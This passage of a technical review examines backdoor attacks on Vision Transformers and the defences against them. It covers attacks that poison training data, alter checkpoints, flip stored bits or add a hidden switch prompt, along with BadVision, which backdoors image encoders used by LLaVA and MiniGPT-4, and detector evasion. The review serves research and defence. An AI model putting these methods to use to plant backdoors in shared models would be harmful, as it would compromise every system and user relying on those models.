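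Across the 33 models, this reduced the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. It also worked on weaker backdoors outside the main group. For BadNets on CIFAR-100, the ASR fell from 39.5%, 78.7% and 85.8% at the three poisoning rates to at most 0.3%. These results are the study's strongest evidence that one direction has a causal role.

The exception is the blended attack on CIFAR-100, where removal reduced the ASR only from 99.5% to 53.9% at 5% poisoning. The ASR of every other attack fell below 5%, so the blended models account for most of the 15.9% average on that dataset. Removal may have worked less well here because it uses the same direction at every position, while the blended picture differs from square to square. But removal worked for the blended attack on CIFAR-10, so this can't be the whole explanation.

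Stopping the attack doesn't always restore the right answer. After removal, the models classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly, compared with 82.0% of clean ones. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to the trigger distorting the image. On CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, accuracy on BadNets images, whose trigger covers little of the picture, returned to 80.7%, about a point below clean accuracy. Accuracy on TrojanNN images reached only 55.7%.

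The small fall in clean accuracy hides some damage to the target class. The appendix reports recall, the share of a class's genuine images that the model still recognises, for a single class that is evidently the target. On CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, recall fell from 90% to zero for TrojanNN, from 75% to 14% for WaNet and from 73% to 38% for BPP. Each class makes up 1% of that test set, so losing one entirely lowers overall accuracy by only one point. The damage must be smaller on CIFAR-10, where losing the whole target class would lower accuracy by nearly ten points and the average fall was 1.5 points.

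In these cases, the direction seems to include features that the model needs to recognise the target class. Removing the direction therefore shows that the backdoor depends on it, but not that it represents only the trigger.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compared the weight changes from clean and poisoned fine-tuning of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Poisoning didn't make the changes noticeably larger, but it turned a few of their directions towards the backdoor. Removing those directions purified the model, but on their own, without the rest of the fine-tuning, they produced a low ASR. A direction can therefore be necessary for a backdoor but not sufficient. *Backdoor Vectors* also represents a backdoor as a vector of weight changes that can be added or subtracted, but this doesn't show when a trigger reaches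 a particular layer.

### When the CLS token receives the trigger

Steering only the CLS token at successive layers gives an estimate of when it receives the trigger. Adding r to the CLS token generally has no effect in the early layers, but the effect then rises sharply over two or three layers.

For SSBA, the rise began at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 5 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with little difference between 5% and 10% poisoning. Other attacks had similar curves across datasets. The layer where the trigger arrives thus seems to depend more on the kind of trigger than on the number of poisoned images, at least once the attack succeeds.

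The triggers of WaNet, SSBA and BPP reach the CLS token in earlier layers than those of BadNets, TrojanNN and the blended attack. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that subtle changes such as a warp can be detected in each token separately, while fixed patterns need detectors that depend on position. The blended trigger is faint and covers the whole image, but it arrives late like the patch triggers because its pattern is fixed, so covering the whole image is not enough to make a trigger arrive early.

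To check whether this applied to other Transformers, they fine-tuned DeiT-S and Swin-S on Tiny ImageNet with BadNets and WaNet at 10% poisoning. For Swin, they used the average of its tokens in place of a CLS token. With BadNets, steering all tokens worked from the earliest layers, but steering the CLS token or the average worked only in the last few. With WaNet, steering all tokens worked only after the first few layers, and steering the CLS token or the average worked from around the middle of the network. The pattern matches ViT-Base, but the test covered only two attacks on one dataset.

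Studies of patch triggers in other settings also suggest that the trigger acts mainly in late layers. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) examined ViTs that guide robots and found that clean and triggered images produced very similar attention in the shallow layers, with the trigger drawing attention mainly in the deeper ones. In *C² Attack*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) used BadNets to poison a large CLIP model (pretrained to match images with captions) and described in words what individual attention heads represented. They report that the trigger changed these descriptions mainly in deeper layers, but they published examples only from layers 20 to 23, so readers can't compare these with early layers. *DetectViT* (2026) reports that a prominent local trigger captures all the heads, while a faint image-wide one captures only some of them fully.

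Training only rewards the correct final answer, so the trigger's information can remain in the image tokens until a late layer moves it to the CLS token. The softmax allows the CLS token to take most of its information from a trigger token in the first layer, but a trained model need not do this.

### Tests with adversarial perturbations

Karayalçin and colleagues also tested the backdoor direction with adversarial perturbations. They computed these with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to change the model's prediction. Each pixel could change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in the CLS token and the backdoor direction. A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

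In most of the CIFAR-100 models, PGD returned roughly 20% to 50% of triggered images to their original class. It did so by largely reversing the backdoor direction in the later layers. The table shows the average similarity for images that returned to their original class in CIFAR-10 models at 10% poisoning.

| Layer | BadNets | TrojanNN | Blended | WaNet | BPP | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
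| 4 | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0.07 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.57 |
| 6 | −0.13 | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.73 | −0.56 | −0.64 |
| 7 | −0.19 | −0.44 | −0.47 | −0.81 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| 9 | −0.40 | −0.77 | −0.94 | −0.82 | −0.90 | −0.91 |
| 10 | −0.85 | −0.81 | −0.96 | −0.78 | −0.90 | −0.95 |

The reversal is already strong at layer 6 for WaNet and BPP but becomes strong only at layer 10 for BadNets. This fits the order found with steering, but the two tests are not independent because they use the same direction. SSBA's early values are harder to interpret because PGD also moves clean images against the SSBA direction in the first layers.

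InputAware's trigger varies between images, as SSBA's does. On CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, its similarity was only −0.08 at layer 10 and then −0.78 at layer 11, so a trigger that varies between images can still arrive late. This supports the explanation that early arrival depends on whether individual tokens can detect the trigger.

How often PGD moved clean images into the target class depended on both the attack and the dataset. On CIFAR-100, it moved between 29% and 41% of images into BPP's target class, but only 0.2% into the blended attack's. At 10% poisoning, it also moved 38% of images into WaNet's target class on CIFAR-10 and 70% into SSBA's on Tiny ImageNet, although the SSBA figure was only 4% at 5% poisoning. On CIFAR-100, the images that reached the target class of BPP or WaNet moved along the backdoor direction in the middle layers. At layer 6 in the models with 10% poisoning,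 the average similarity was 0.80 for BPP and 0.68 for WaNet. It was only 0.05 for BadNets, so those images reached the target class without following the backdoor direction. Small perturbations can evidently imitate some subtle triggers but not a strong patch.

### A detector that uses only the weights

Subtle triggers appear in early layers, which suggested a way to detect a poisoned model without any images. Each class has a vector cᵢ in the final classifier, and the model's score for that class rises when the CLS token moves along cᵢ. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, an early layer can directly influence the final score by writing along cᵢ. The early layers of a clean model are unlikely to favour one class strongly.

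The detector multiplies cᵢ by the output matrices of the first few layers and counts the entries of the result whose absolute value exceeds a threshold t. This gives a score sᵢ for every class. It then compares the two highest scores:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t)

Here σ is the standard deviation of all the scores except the highest. Karayalçin and colleagues treat a model as suspicious if Z is above 3. If the top class scores 60, the next scores 12 and σ is 6, then Z is 8, and the top class is the suspected target.

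The method takes about a minute per model. It readily detects WaNet and BPP, is borderline on SSBA, and fails on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. This fits the timing results, since there is little reason to expect early layers to write towards the target class when a trigger affects the CLS token only in late layers.

Success also depends on the threshold and the number of layers examined. Karayalçin and colleagues tried many combinations and reported Z for the poisoned models, but gave no false positive rate for clean ones. A defender would need a fixed setting and its false positive rate to know what a Z above 3 means in practice. Karayalçin and colleagues also note that an attacker who controls the training could fairly easily avoid this signature.

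### Whether convolutional networks differ

The rest of the method is a research tool, because calculating r requires the trigger. A defender who knew the trigger could also retrain the model directly on triggered images with correct labels. The study shows how ViTs carry a backdoor, but it included no CNNs, so it doesn't show whether CNNs carry one differently.

CNN researchers already use the same average difference under the name "trigger-activated change". Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimated it without knowing the trigger. For each class k, they searched for the shortest vector s that, when added to the features before the last layer, would make the network assign every clean image in a small reference set to k:

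(w_k − w_j)·(φ(x) + s) ≥ 0 for every image x and every other class j

The target class's vector should be unusually short, because poisoning has brought that class's decision boundary closer to the clean images. In a ResNet18 poisoned with BadNets on CIFAR-10, the target's vector was 2.35 standard deviations shorter than the average over classes, while the next shortest was only 0.44 standard deviations shorter than average. The estimated vectors also closely resembled the real trigger-activated changes.

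Iwahana and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the correct class even with s added. Over six attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. Fine-tuning can change much more than one direction, so this isn't the same test as weight removal. Still, a single vector described the trigger's effect in a CNN well enough to guide a repair, so backdoor directions are probably not unique to Transformers.

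Triggers might still take effect at different depths in ViTs and convolutional networks. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP models that use ResNet and ViT image encoders. It reconstructed the trigger of BadCLIP, an attack that uses a local patch, and measured the average change the reconstructed trigger caused in each layer, divided by the size of the average clean activation. In the ResNet50 version, this ratio was no higher than 0.18 in the first three stages, then rose to 1.38 in the last. In ViT-B/16, it peaked at 0.34 in the fourth of 12 blocks and fell to 0.17 in the last.

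This is the closest available comparison of the two architectures. It can be consistent with the late arrival of patch triggers in ViTs, despite the apparent conflict, because a patch can change the image tokens in an early block long before the CLS token receives the information, and the ratio apparently covers the whole output of a block. The ratio can also fall because clean activations grow as successive blocks add to the residual stream, even if the trigger's effect stays the same size. Sun and colleagues' results therefore suggest that a CNN and a ViT differ in where their activations change most, but they don't establish that the two use the trigger at different depths.

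## Attacks designed for Vision Transformers

The side-by-side experiments mostly tested ViTs with triggers from earlier work on CNNs. Since 2021, several groups have instead designed attacks around the attention weights and tokens that distinguish ViTs from CNNs. These groups assume different attackers, from someone who can only add images to a training set to a cloud provider that runs the finished model, so their attack success rates (ASRs) can't be ranked against one another.

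### Poisoned training data

After comparing plain triggers, Yuan and colleagues designed the BadViT attack. Its trigger fills one square of the grid, and they compute its pixels to attract as much attention as possible in every layer. This raises the trigger's score in the softmax before the model has seen any poisoned image. The attacker then supplies mislabelled images containing the trigger and cannot alter the training procedure. But computing the trigger requires the pretrained model's weights and part of its training data, so this attacker knows far more than the one Chen and colleagues assumed.

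Clean models classified at most 0.02% of images with the trigger as the target class, so the trigger evidently doesn't resemble that class. After one epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet with 10% of the images poisoned, the ASR was 100% on three sizes of DeiT and three sizes of LeViT, a Transformer that begins with convolutional layers. The trigger makes the model attend to one square, and training on the poisoned labels links the trigger to the target class.

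The advantage over a plain white square appears at low poisoning rates. These are the ASRs on DeiT-T:

| Poisoning rate | Optimised trigger | White square |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 96.3% |
| 4% | 100% | 95.6% |
| 2% | 100% | 94.2% |
| 1% | 100% | 0.02% |
| 0.2% | 95.3% | 0.02% |

A poisoning rate of 0.2% is about 2,600 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The white square needs a rate above 1%, so optimising the trigger reduced the number of poisoned images needed at least fivefold.

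This is strong evidence that the design of the trigger matters, but weaker evidence that attention is the reason. A white square is probably a poor trigger for ImageNet because many of the photographs have a white background, where a white square in the corner changes nothing. A square of random colours would be a better control. If it also worked at 0.2%, its distinctive pixels would be enough to explain the result.

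The optimised trigger doesn't have to fill its square. A 4-by-4-pixel version, which covers about 6% of the square, still reached 99.9%. A faint version, limited to 4/255 of the brightness range, reached 98%.

Yuan and colleagues also reused the ImageNet trigger on CIFAR-10 without changing any labels. The ASR was 95.7% at a poisoning rate of 10%, evidently counted as a share of the target class. Turner and colleagues had found that a plain stamp mostly fails in a clean-label attack, even at a rate of 25%. But the two studies used different networks and training procedures, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger.

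In *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model and only supplies mislabelled images. Their attack, AGEB, uses a pretrained ViT to find the pixels with the largest attention gradients, on the premise that different ViTs attend to similar parts of the same image. It then applies erosion, which replaces each chosen pixel with the darkest value nearby, mixes the result with the original and adds a small constant signal. The trigger depends on the contents of each image, so no single square contains all of it.

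On ViT-Base and two DeiTs, AGEB reached ASRs between 95% and 99.9% on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Guo and colleagues credit the attention gradients and say that they clearly outperform a random choice of pixels. Their own figures for DeiT-S on ImageNette give this little support:

| Version of the attack | Pixels chosen by attention gradient | Pixels chosen at random |
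|---|---|---|
| Basic | 70.3% | 78.0% |
| With the constant signal | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| With the signal and mixing | 94.8% | 90.5% |

Random pixels did better than those chosen by gradients in two of the three versions, while the gradient-chosen pixels led by 4.3 points in the last. The main results give an ASR of 97.0% for the same network and dataset, so a change of settings or a new run can shift the ASR by about half that lead. Adding the constant signal raised one column by 19 points and the other by nearly 14, far more than the choice of pixels did. AGEB is an effective faint trigger on ViTs, but attention may contribute little to its success.

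### A checkpoint without its training data

In DBIA, a 2021 attack by Lv and colleagues, the attacker is an insider at a model-sharing site who can alter a checkpoint but has none of its training data. To replace that data, they used 2,000 CIFAR-10 images for models trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 images for models trained on CIFAR-10.

Substitute images have no correct labels for the model's task. If the attacker labels all of them as the target class, the model may learn to predict that class for every image. Lv and colleagues therefore computed a 48 by 48 pixel trigger that draws the model's attention from the background to itself, so that the model would learn about the trigger and little else. They then adjusted at most 6% of the weights and limited how much each could change.

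On triggered ImageNet images, the attack success rate was 79.3% for ViT, 97.4% for DeiT and 98.2% for Swin, and clean accuracy fell by one to two points. On CIFAR-10, it was 99.9% for ViT and DeiT but 73.4% for Swin.

The amount of attention the trigger received was a poor predictor of attack success. In the ImageNet models, the trigger received about 15 times as much attention as the background in DeiT, 7 times as much in ViT and only 1.4 times as much in Swin, which had the highest ASR. The comparison is rough because Lv and colleagues measured attention differently for Swin, but it fits the earlier point that attention weight is not the same as influence.

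They also tried the method on two CNNs. A CNN has no attention weights to maximise, so they instead used techniques such as Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction. The ASR was only 33.7% on ResNet50 and 33.2% on VGG19, and clean accuracy fell by 12 and 18 points respectively.

DBIA thus works much better on Transformers, but an attacker with the same access could use another method on a CNN. TrojanNN, from 2017, also needs no original data, but it reconstructs a training image for every class, which is slow when there are 1,000 classes. Lv and colleagues estimated that on DeiT it would take about 500 times as long as DBIA. Their results are therefore better evidence that a ViT can be attacked quickly than that it is more vulnerable than a CNN.

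### Changes to stored weights

*TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) changes the model's weights in the computer's memory, without altering the training data. It relies on RowHammer, a known hardware attack that flips bits in memory cells by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. The attacker has to know the architecture, the weights and their location in memory, and needs a few hundred test images.

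Zheng and colleagues use a trigger of up to nine separate squares, placed where pixels most affect the target class's score. They optimise it both to attract the model's attention and to produce the target class, so it is partly an adversarial patch. In a clean DeiT-small, it sent 31% of images to the target class, compared with 0.01% for BadViT's trigger. Changing 84 weights, or 345 bits, raised the ASR to 99.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 79.5% to 79.1%. The model has about 22 million 8-bit weights, so the attack changes about two bits in a million.

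Zheng and colleagues assumed that RowHammer could flip the chosen bits and did not attack real memory chips. Their experiment shows how few bit flips a backdoor needs, but not how hard it is to flip exactly those bits on a running server.

Attention contributed more to stealth than to the ASR. In tests that changed 384 weights, an ordinary block-shaped trigger achieved an ASR of 94.7%. Spreading the trigger over important squares raised the ASR to 96.8%, and adding the attention goal raised it to almost 100%. Clean accuracy rose from 75.0% to 77.5% and then to 79.2%, close to that of the original model. The attention goal probably helps because a trigger that already receives the model's attention can work with less disruptive changes to the weights.

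For comparison, Zheng and colleagues applied two bit-flipping attacks designed for CNNs to DeiT-small. Both reached an ASR of about 95%, but clean accuracy fell by 9 to 11 points. This test measures how well CNN attacks transfer to a ViT, not how well a CNN would resist TrojViT. Zheng and colleagues also found that moving a trigger raised its ASR from 89.6% to 94.7%. They expected a CNN to be insensitive to such a move but did not test one.

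The comparison also lists an ASR of 97.38% for DBIA on DeiT-small. This may not be a new measurement, because Lv and colleagues had reported exactly the same figure for a more accurate DeiT.

Because the attack concentrates its changes in the last layers, Zheng and colleagues defended against it simply by storing the final weight matrix as a product of several smaller matrices, so that flipping one bit no longer changed a single chosen weight. The ASR on DeiT-small fell to 75%, which is still high enough to be a serious backdoor, and the attacker had to change 50% more weights.

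### An extra prompt token

Visual prompt tuning adapts a large ViT to a new task by training a small set of extra tokens while the backbone stays frozen. The network processes these tokens together with the image tokens. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) considers a cloud provider that trains the extra tokens for a customer and then runs the model.

SWARM adds an extra token that acts as a switch. Without the token, the model classifies even triggered images correctly, so a customer's tests cannot activate the backdoor. When the provider attaches the token, adding a faint noise pattern to an image makes the model predict the target class. Training optimises for both behaviours, and another loss term keeps the features of clean images nearly the same with or without the token.

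Across 17 classification tasks with 1,000 training images each, SWARM's average ASR was 97.9%. Its average clean accuracy was 60.0% with the switch token, compared with 61.5% for prompts without an attack. ISSBA, adapted to the same prompts, had nearly as high an ASR (96.3%) but a clean accuracy of only 55.2%. SWARM's main advantages are therefore its switch and its small effect on clean images.

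Yang, Bai and colleagues also tested other backbones on CIFAR-100. The ASR was 97.0% on ViT, 97.7% on Swin and 96.6% on ConvNeXt, a CNN. ConvNeXt has no tokens, so the learned prompt must enter it in another form, yet the attack worked about as well and did not lower the model's clean accuracy. SWARM thus exploits prompt tuning in general, although Yang, Bai and colleagues present it as an attack on ViTs.

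The attacker in this scenario controls almost everything. A provider that runs the customer's model could also swap in a second model or alter the answers directly. The switch token reduces the resources the deception needs, because the provider stores only one extra vector for each task.

### Models that take their task from examples

Some vision models have no fixed task. The user supplies an example image with the desired output, such as a photograph and its segmentation, and then a new image. The model infers the task from the example and produces the corresponding output for the new image.

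In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in a large ViT of this kind. A green square on the new image was meant to make the model return an entirely green picture. They assume the attacker has full access to the model and its training data, retrains the model for a few epochs, and publishes the altered checkpoint.

The model outputs an image, so there is no target class and no ordinary ASR. Abad and colleagues measured how far the trigger lowered the model's usual score on each task. They first tried to affect only one task. The first row of the table gives the original model's scores on clean images, and the other rows give the poisoned models' scores on triggered images. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

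| Poisoned task | Segmentation | Low-light enhancement | Rain removal | Single-object segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Segmentation | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Low-light enhancement | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Rain removal | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

Poisoning low-light enhancement or rain removal mainly damaged the poisoned task, while poisoning segmentation also damaged other tasks. Single-object segmentation, which the model wasn't trained on, almost stopped working, and depth estimation errors nearly quadrupled. The green square alone can't explain this, because the model poisoned on low-light images still segmented triggered images as well as the original model did. The backdoor seems to spread to related tasks the same way the model's ordinary abilities do.

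In a second attack, Abad and colleagues poisoned two tasks one after the other to try to make the trigger work on any task. When one of the two tasks was segmentation, the backdoor affected every task they tested, and the score for single-object segmentation could fall to zero.

The low-light attack needed 121 altered samples. Abad and colleagues describe this as 0.06% of the 191,517 samples used to train the original model, but it is also 25% of the low-light dataset. The second figure is more informative because the attacker retrains the model on that dataset. Lower poisoning rates had little effect.

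A matching experiment on CNNs would need a CNN that can infer a task from examples. The study therefore identifies a risk of flexible models, but it does not directly show whether attention or convolution is easier to attack.

### Shared image encoders

CLIP is trained to match images with captions, using one encoder for images and another for text. It classifies an image by finding the class description whose vector is most similar to the image's. An attacker can poison it by pairing images that contain the trigger with captions about the target class. According to *CleanCLIP* (2023), the first successful attack on such models used the BadNets trigger on 0.01% of the pretraining data.

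Defenders can weaken these backdoors by fine-tuning the model on clean data. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu et al., 2024) presents an attack designed to survive this. It optimises the trigger so that triggered images already lie close to the target class's descriptions and to genuine images of that class. Planting the backdoor then requires only small changes to the weights, which later training on clean data does little to undo.

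Bai and colleagues (2024) used the name *BadCLIP* for a different attack, which works through learned prompts and has an ASR above 99% in most of their tests. They acknowledge that it requires full knowledge of the CLIP model. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports a near-perfect ASR at 0.3% poisoning across five architectures and nineteen defences.

The attack by Liang and colleagues doesn't depend on a Transformer image encoder. Sun and colleagues, who compared the layers of poisoned CLIP models, studied the attack on CLIP with a ResNet50 encoder as well as with a ViT.

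Image encoders also provide visual input to larger systems. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 pass the output of a pretrained ViT to a language model. Their developers kept the ViT frozen, so training the rest of the system could not overwrite a backdoor in it.

Liu and Zhang (2025) present an attack called BadVision in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. The attacker alters a public encoder using 5,000 images and republishes it, without knowing which language model will use it. Adding a fixed, faint pattern to an image then makes the encoder produce features similar to those of one chosen picture, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The language model answers as if the user had sent that picture.

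The altered encoder must meet three conditions: triggered images must produce features like those of the chosen picture, clean images must keep their original features, and other faint patterns must have no special effect. The third condition makes the backdoor harder to find, because some detectors search for any small pattern that makes the encoder produce similar features for different images.

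Liu and Zhang counted an attack as successful if the main subject of the chosen picture appeared in the caption. The ASR was 100% on LLaVA and 98–99% on MiniGPT-4 across five datasets. With unaltered encoders, the trigger succeeded on 10–53% of images with LLaVA and at most 3% with MiniGPT-4. On eight benchmarks, the trigger lowered LLaVA's scores by 77.6% on average, while scores on clean images fell by 1.4 points. The same encoder also worked in a larger version of LLaVA without further training.

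Ordinary attacks on CLIP don't bring the model's representation of a triggered image much closer to that of a picture the attacker chose. A classifier only needs the triggered image to be closer to one class description than to the others, but an answer about a scene depends on its details. When Liu and Zhang tried the method of Liang and colleagues on two CLIP ViTs, the average similarity between triggered images and the chosen picture rose by only about 0.01.

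Attack success also varies widely among ViTs. BadEncoder, an older attack that uses a visible white square as its trigger, succeeded on at least 99% of images with MiniGPT-4's encoder but on about 2% with LLaVA's. Two ViTs can evidently differ in vulnerability as much as a ViT and a CNN.

BadVision extends the problem beyond image classification. It has no target class for Neural Cleanse to search for, and a wrong answer can be a coherent description of a scene that isn't in the image. One altered encoder can also affect many systems whose developers never trained an image classifier. According to *DetectViT*, most multimodal models now use ViTs as their image encoders, often from third-party checkpoints. Some of the risk to ViTs therefore comes from their popularity and would apply equally to a CNN shared as widely.

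This argument is based on how developers build such systems, not on a known incident. In all the experiments in this section, researchers attacked their own copies of the models. The results show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone has planted a backdoor in a vision model that people use.

### Convolutional networks under the same attacks

A high ASR on a ViT shows that an attacker with the stated access can succeed. To show that ViTs are more vulnerable than CNNs, researchers would also have to design a trigger for a CNN with the same access and comparable effort, which few have done.

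| Attack | Test on a CNN |
|---|---|
| BadViT | ResNets, but only with plain triggers |
| AGEB | None |
| DBIA | ResNet50 and VGG19, with a substitute for attention; ASR about 33% |
| TrojViT | None |
| SWARM | ConvNeXt, with its own optimised trigger; ASR 96.6%, against 97.0% for ViT |
| In-context backdoors | None |
| BadVision | None |

SWARM provides the fairest comparison, and the difference is negligible. But both ASRs are close to 100%, so a difference might still appear with a weaker trigger or less training.

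BadViT falls just short of a fair comparison between ViTs and CNNs. The caption of its main results mentions both, but all six networks listed are DeiTs or LeViTs. Yuan and colleagues did not optimise a trigger for the ResNets. The increase from 96.3% to 100% on DeiT-T at 10% poisoning comes from comparing two triggers on the same ViT.

Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*, optimise triggers for both CNNs and ViTs. They argue that the CNN method cannot be applied directly to ViTs, so they target neurons in a different layer and give extra weight to the most important ones. Using the best available method for each architecture is reasonable, since a real attacker would do the same. But if one method is better developed, the difference in ASR between the architectures will partly reflect the researchers' skill.

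BadViT seems to lack a comparison with an equivalent attack on a ResNet. BadViT's trigger is optimised to attract attention, so the ResNet's would be optimised to produce unusually large activations. Researchers could lower the poisoning rate for both networks until each attack failed. If the ResNet attack also worked at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, BadViT's efficiency would come from optimisation in general and not from a special weakness of attention.

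## How detectors developed on convolutional networks perform on Transformers

Most backdoor defences were developed on CNNs, so someone who wants to check a downloaded ViT will probably start with one of those. Some run on a ViT unchanged, while others rely on parts of a CNN that a ViT doesn't have. Many defences also fail on CNNs when the dataset or the trigger changes, so a poor result on a ViT is weak evidence that the Transformer is the cause without the same test on a CNN.

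### What each defence needs from the network

STRIP and Neural Cleanse run on a ViT just as they run on a ResNet, because neither depends on the internal design of the layers. STRIP needs only the model's predictions, while Neural Cleanse also needs gradients, which describe how the class scores change with each pixel. Spectral Signatures looks for outliers among the internal features of the training images. It needs one feature vector per image, and a ViT's final CLS token can serve as that vector.

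Pruning methods are harder to transfer. In a CNN, the natural unit to delete is a channel, meaning the responses of one filter at all positions. Channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP) looks for channels that can react unusually strongly to a small change in their input, and it needs no images to do so. If a filter has weights w, a change δ in its input changes its output by w·δ, which is at most ‖w‖·‖δ‖. Many CNNs then apply batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation σ and multiplies by a learned factor γ. In simplified form, the strongest possible reaction per unit of change is

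‖w‖·|γ|/σ

If most channels in a layer have values near 1 and one has a value of 6, CLP deletes that one.

A ViT's MLP units also have weights, so a defender can calculate ‖w‖ for each one. But ViTs use layer normalisation, which computes a new mean and standard deviation from each token's entries, so there is no stored σ to put into the formula. The formula fits attention even less well, because an attention score is the product of a query and a key that are both computed from the image. How much a head's output changes when one token changes therefore depends on the other tokens.

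According to *BackdoorBench*, three other pruning methods (ANP, EP and BNP) need information from batch-normalisation layers. BNP uses the statistics stored in these layers, which retain a trace of the training data. For example, a channel might have a mean of 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, with a variance of 1 in both cases. If 10% of the training images carry the trigger, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is 1 + 0.1·0.9·25 = 3.25. A defender who runs clean images through the network measures a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the mismatch exposes the channel. A downloaded ViT doesn't store these statistics, and the defender can't recreate them without the poisoned training set.

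ANP should be easier to adapt. It perturbs each neuron in the most harmful direction and deletes the most sensitive ones. Batch normalisation is a convenient place to apply the perturbation, but an extra scale factor on each MLP unit could work too.

| Defence | What it uses | Counterpart in a ViT |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Predictions | The same |
| Neural Cleanse | Predictions and pixel gradients | The same |
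| Spectral Signatures | One feature vector per image | CLS token |
| Fine-Pruning | Each unit's activity on clean images | MLP units |
| CLP | Filter weights and batch normalisation | MLP weights, but no stored σ |
| ANP | Each neuron's sensitivity to perturbation | MLP units with added scale factors |
| BNP | Stored batch statistics | None |

### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse needs no redesign, so it allows a direct comparison. For each class c, it searches for a mask m and a pattern t that minimise

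Σ ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·t), c) + λ·Σ m

The first sum runs over a set of clean images and is small when the pattern sends them all to class c. The second adds up the mask's values over all pixels, so it roughly counts how many pixels the pattern replaces. The factor λ controls how strongly the search favours small masks.

The method then compares the mask sizes. If sₖ is the size for class k, the anomaly index of that class is

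|sₖ − median| / (1.4826·MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to one standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Suppose seven classes have mask sizes of 20, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the class with size 20 has an index of 80/14.8 = 5.4, while the class with size 115 has an index of only 1.0.

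Yuan and colleagues applied this method to the first 40 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which included their target class. The index was 2.74 for a backdoored DeiT-T and 4.63 for a backdoored ResNet18, and the method correctly identified the target class in both. The backdoor was thus detectable in both networks, but less distinct in the DeiT-T.

An index of 2.74 is fairly weak evidence of a backdoor. If a clean model's mask sizes were normally distributed, at least one of 40 classes would have a mask small enough to reach 2.74 about 12% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% of the time for 4.63. A defender who doesn't know the target class would also have to search all 1,000 classes, and about three of them would pass 2.74 by chance. Real mask sizes may not be normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide. Running the same search on clean DeiTs would give the actual false positive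 rate. The comparison also rests on only one index for each architecture.

Against BadViT, the attack with a trigger optimised to attract attention, the index was 2.56. Yuan and colleagues count this as a successful detection, but the method identified class 20 as the target instead of class 30. The mask for class 20 had a size of 11, compared with 332 for class 30. The mask for the true target was therefore larger than the real trigger, which covers 256 pixels.

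A likely reason is that the search accepts any pattern that works, whether or not the attacker used it. BadViT's trigger is a detailed mosaic that a gradient-based search may never find. Even clean ViTs are vulnerable to small adversarial patterns that fill one token, and the mask for class 20 may be one of these.

The wrong answer matters more for repair than for detection. A user who rejects suspicious models would still have rejected this one, but a defender who retrained it to ignore the pattern found for class 20 could leave the real backdoor in place.

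Yuan and colleagues also noticed that the masks recovered from ViTs lined up with the grid squares and looked more regular than those from CNNs. They attribute this to how ViTs process images.

Their BadViT test didn't include an optimised trigger on a ResNet for comparison, so it can't show that only ViTs allow this kind of evasion. CNNs allow other kinds, since the final version of WaNet was designed to get past the same detector. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, a 2025 review of defences, ran a broader test. It poisoned ten models and tried to identify them with Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, Unicorn and BAN. On average, the detectors did slightly better on ResNet18 than on the other networks, but those included two CNNs as well as a ViT. The type of attack had a clearer effect. The detectors found successful BadNets backdoors in different architectures but missed those of Narcissus,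 a clean-label attack.

### STRIP and the size of the dataset

STRIP blends an image with clean ones and usually measures the uncertainty of the model's predictions by their entropy, −Σ pₖ·log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of class k. If the model assigns 99% probability to the target class in a task with 1,000 classes and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.12. If it splits the probability equally between two classes, the entropy is 0.69. STRIP flags an image when its average entropy is unusually low. The model may also predict the same class for most blends of a clean photograph with one prominent object, so the entropies of clean and triggered images can overlap.

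The softmax is one reason STRIP might work less well on ViTs. If an equal blend with another image halves the trigger token's score from 8 to 4, its attention weight in the earlier example falls from 94% to 22%. In a CNN with average pooling, halving the trigger's activation only halves its contribution. Blending might therefore move a triggered image out of its target class more easily on a ViT, and STRIP would then mistake it for a clean image. But this calculation covers only one head, and a well-trained backdoor may have enough margin to survive the blend.

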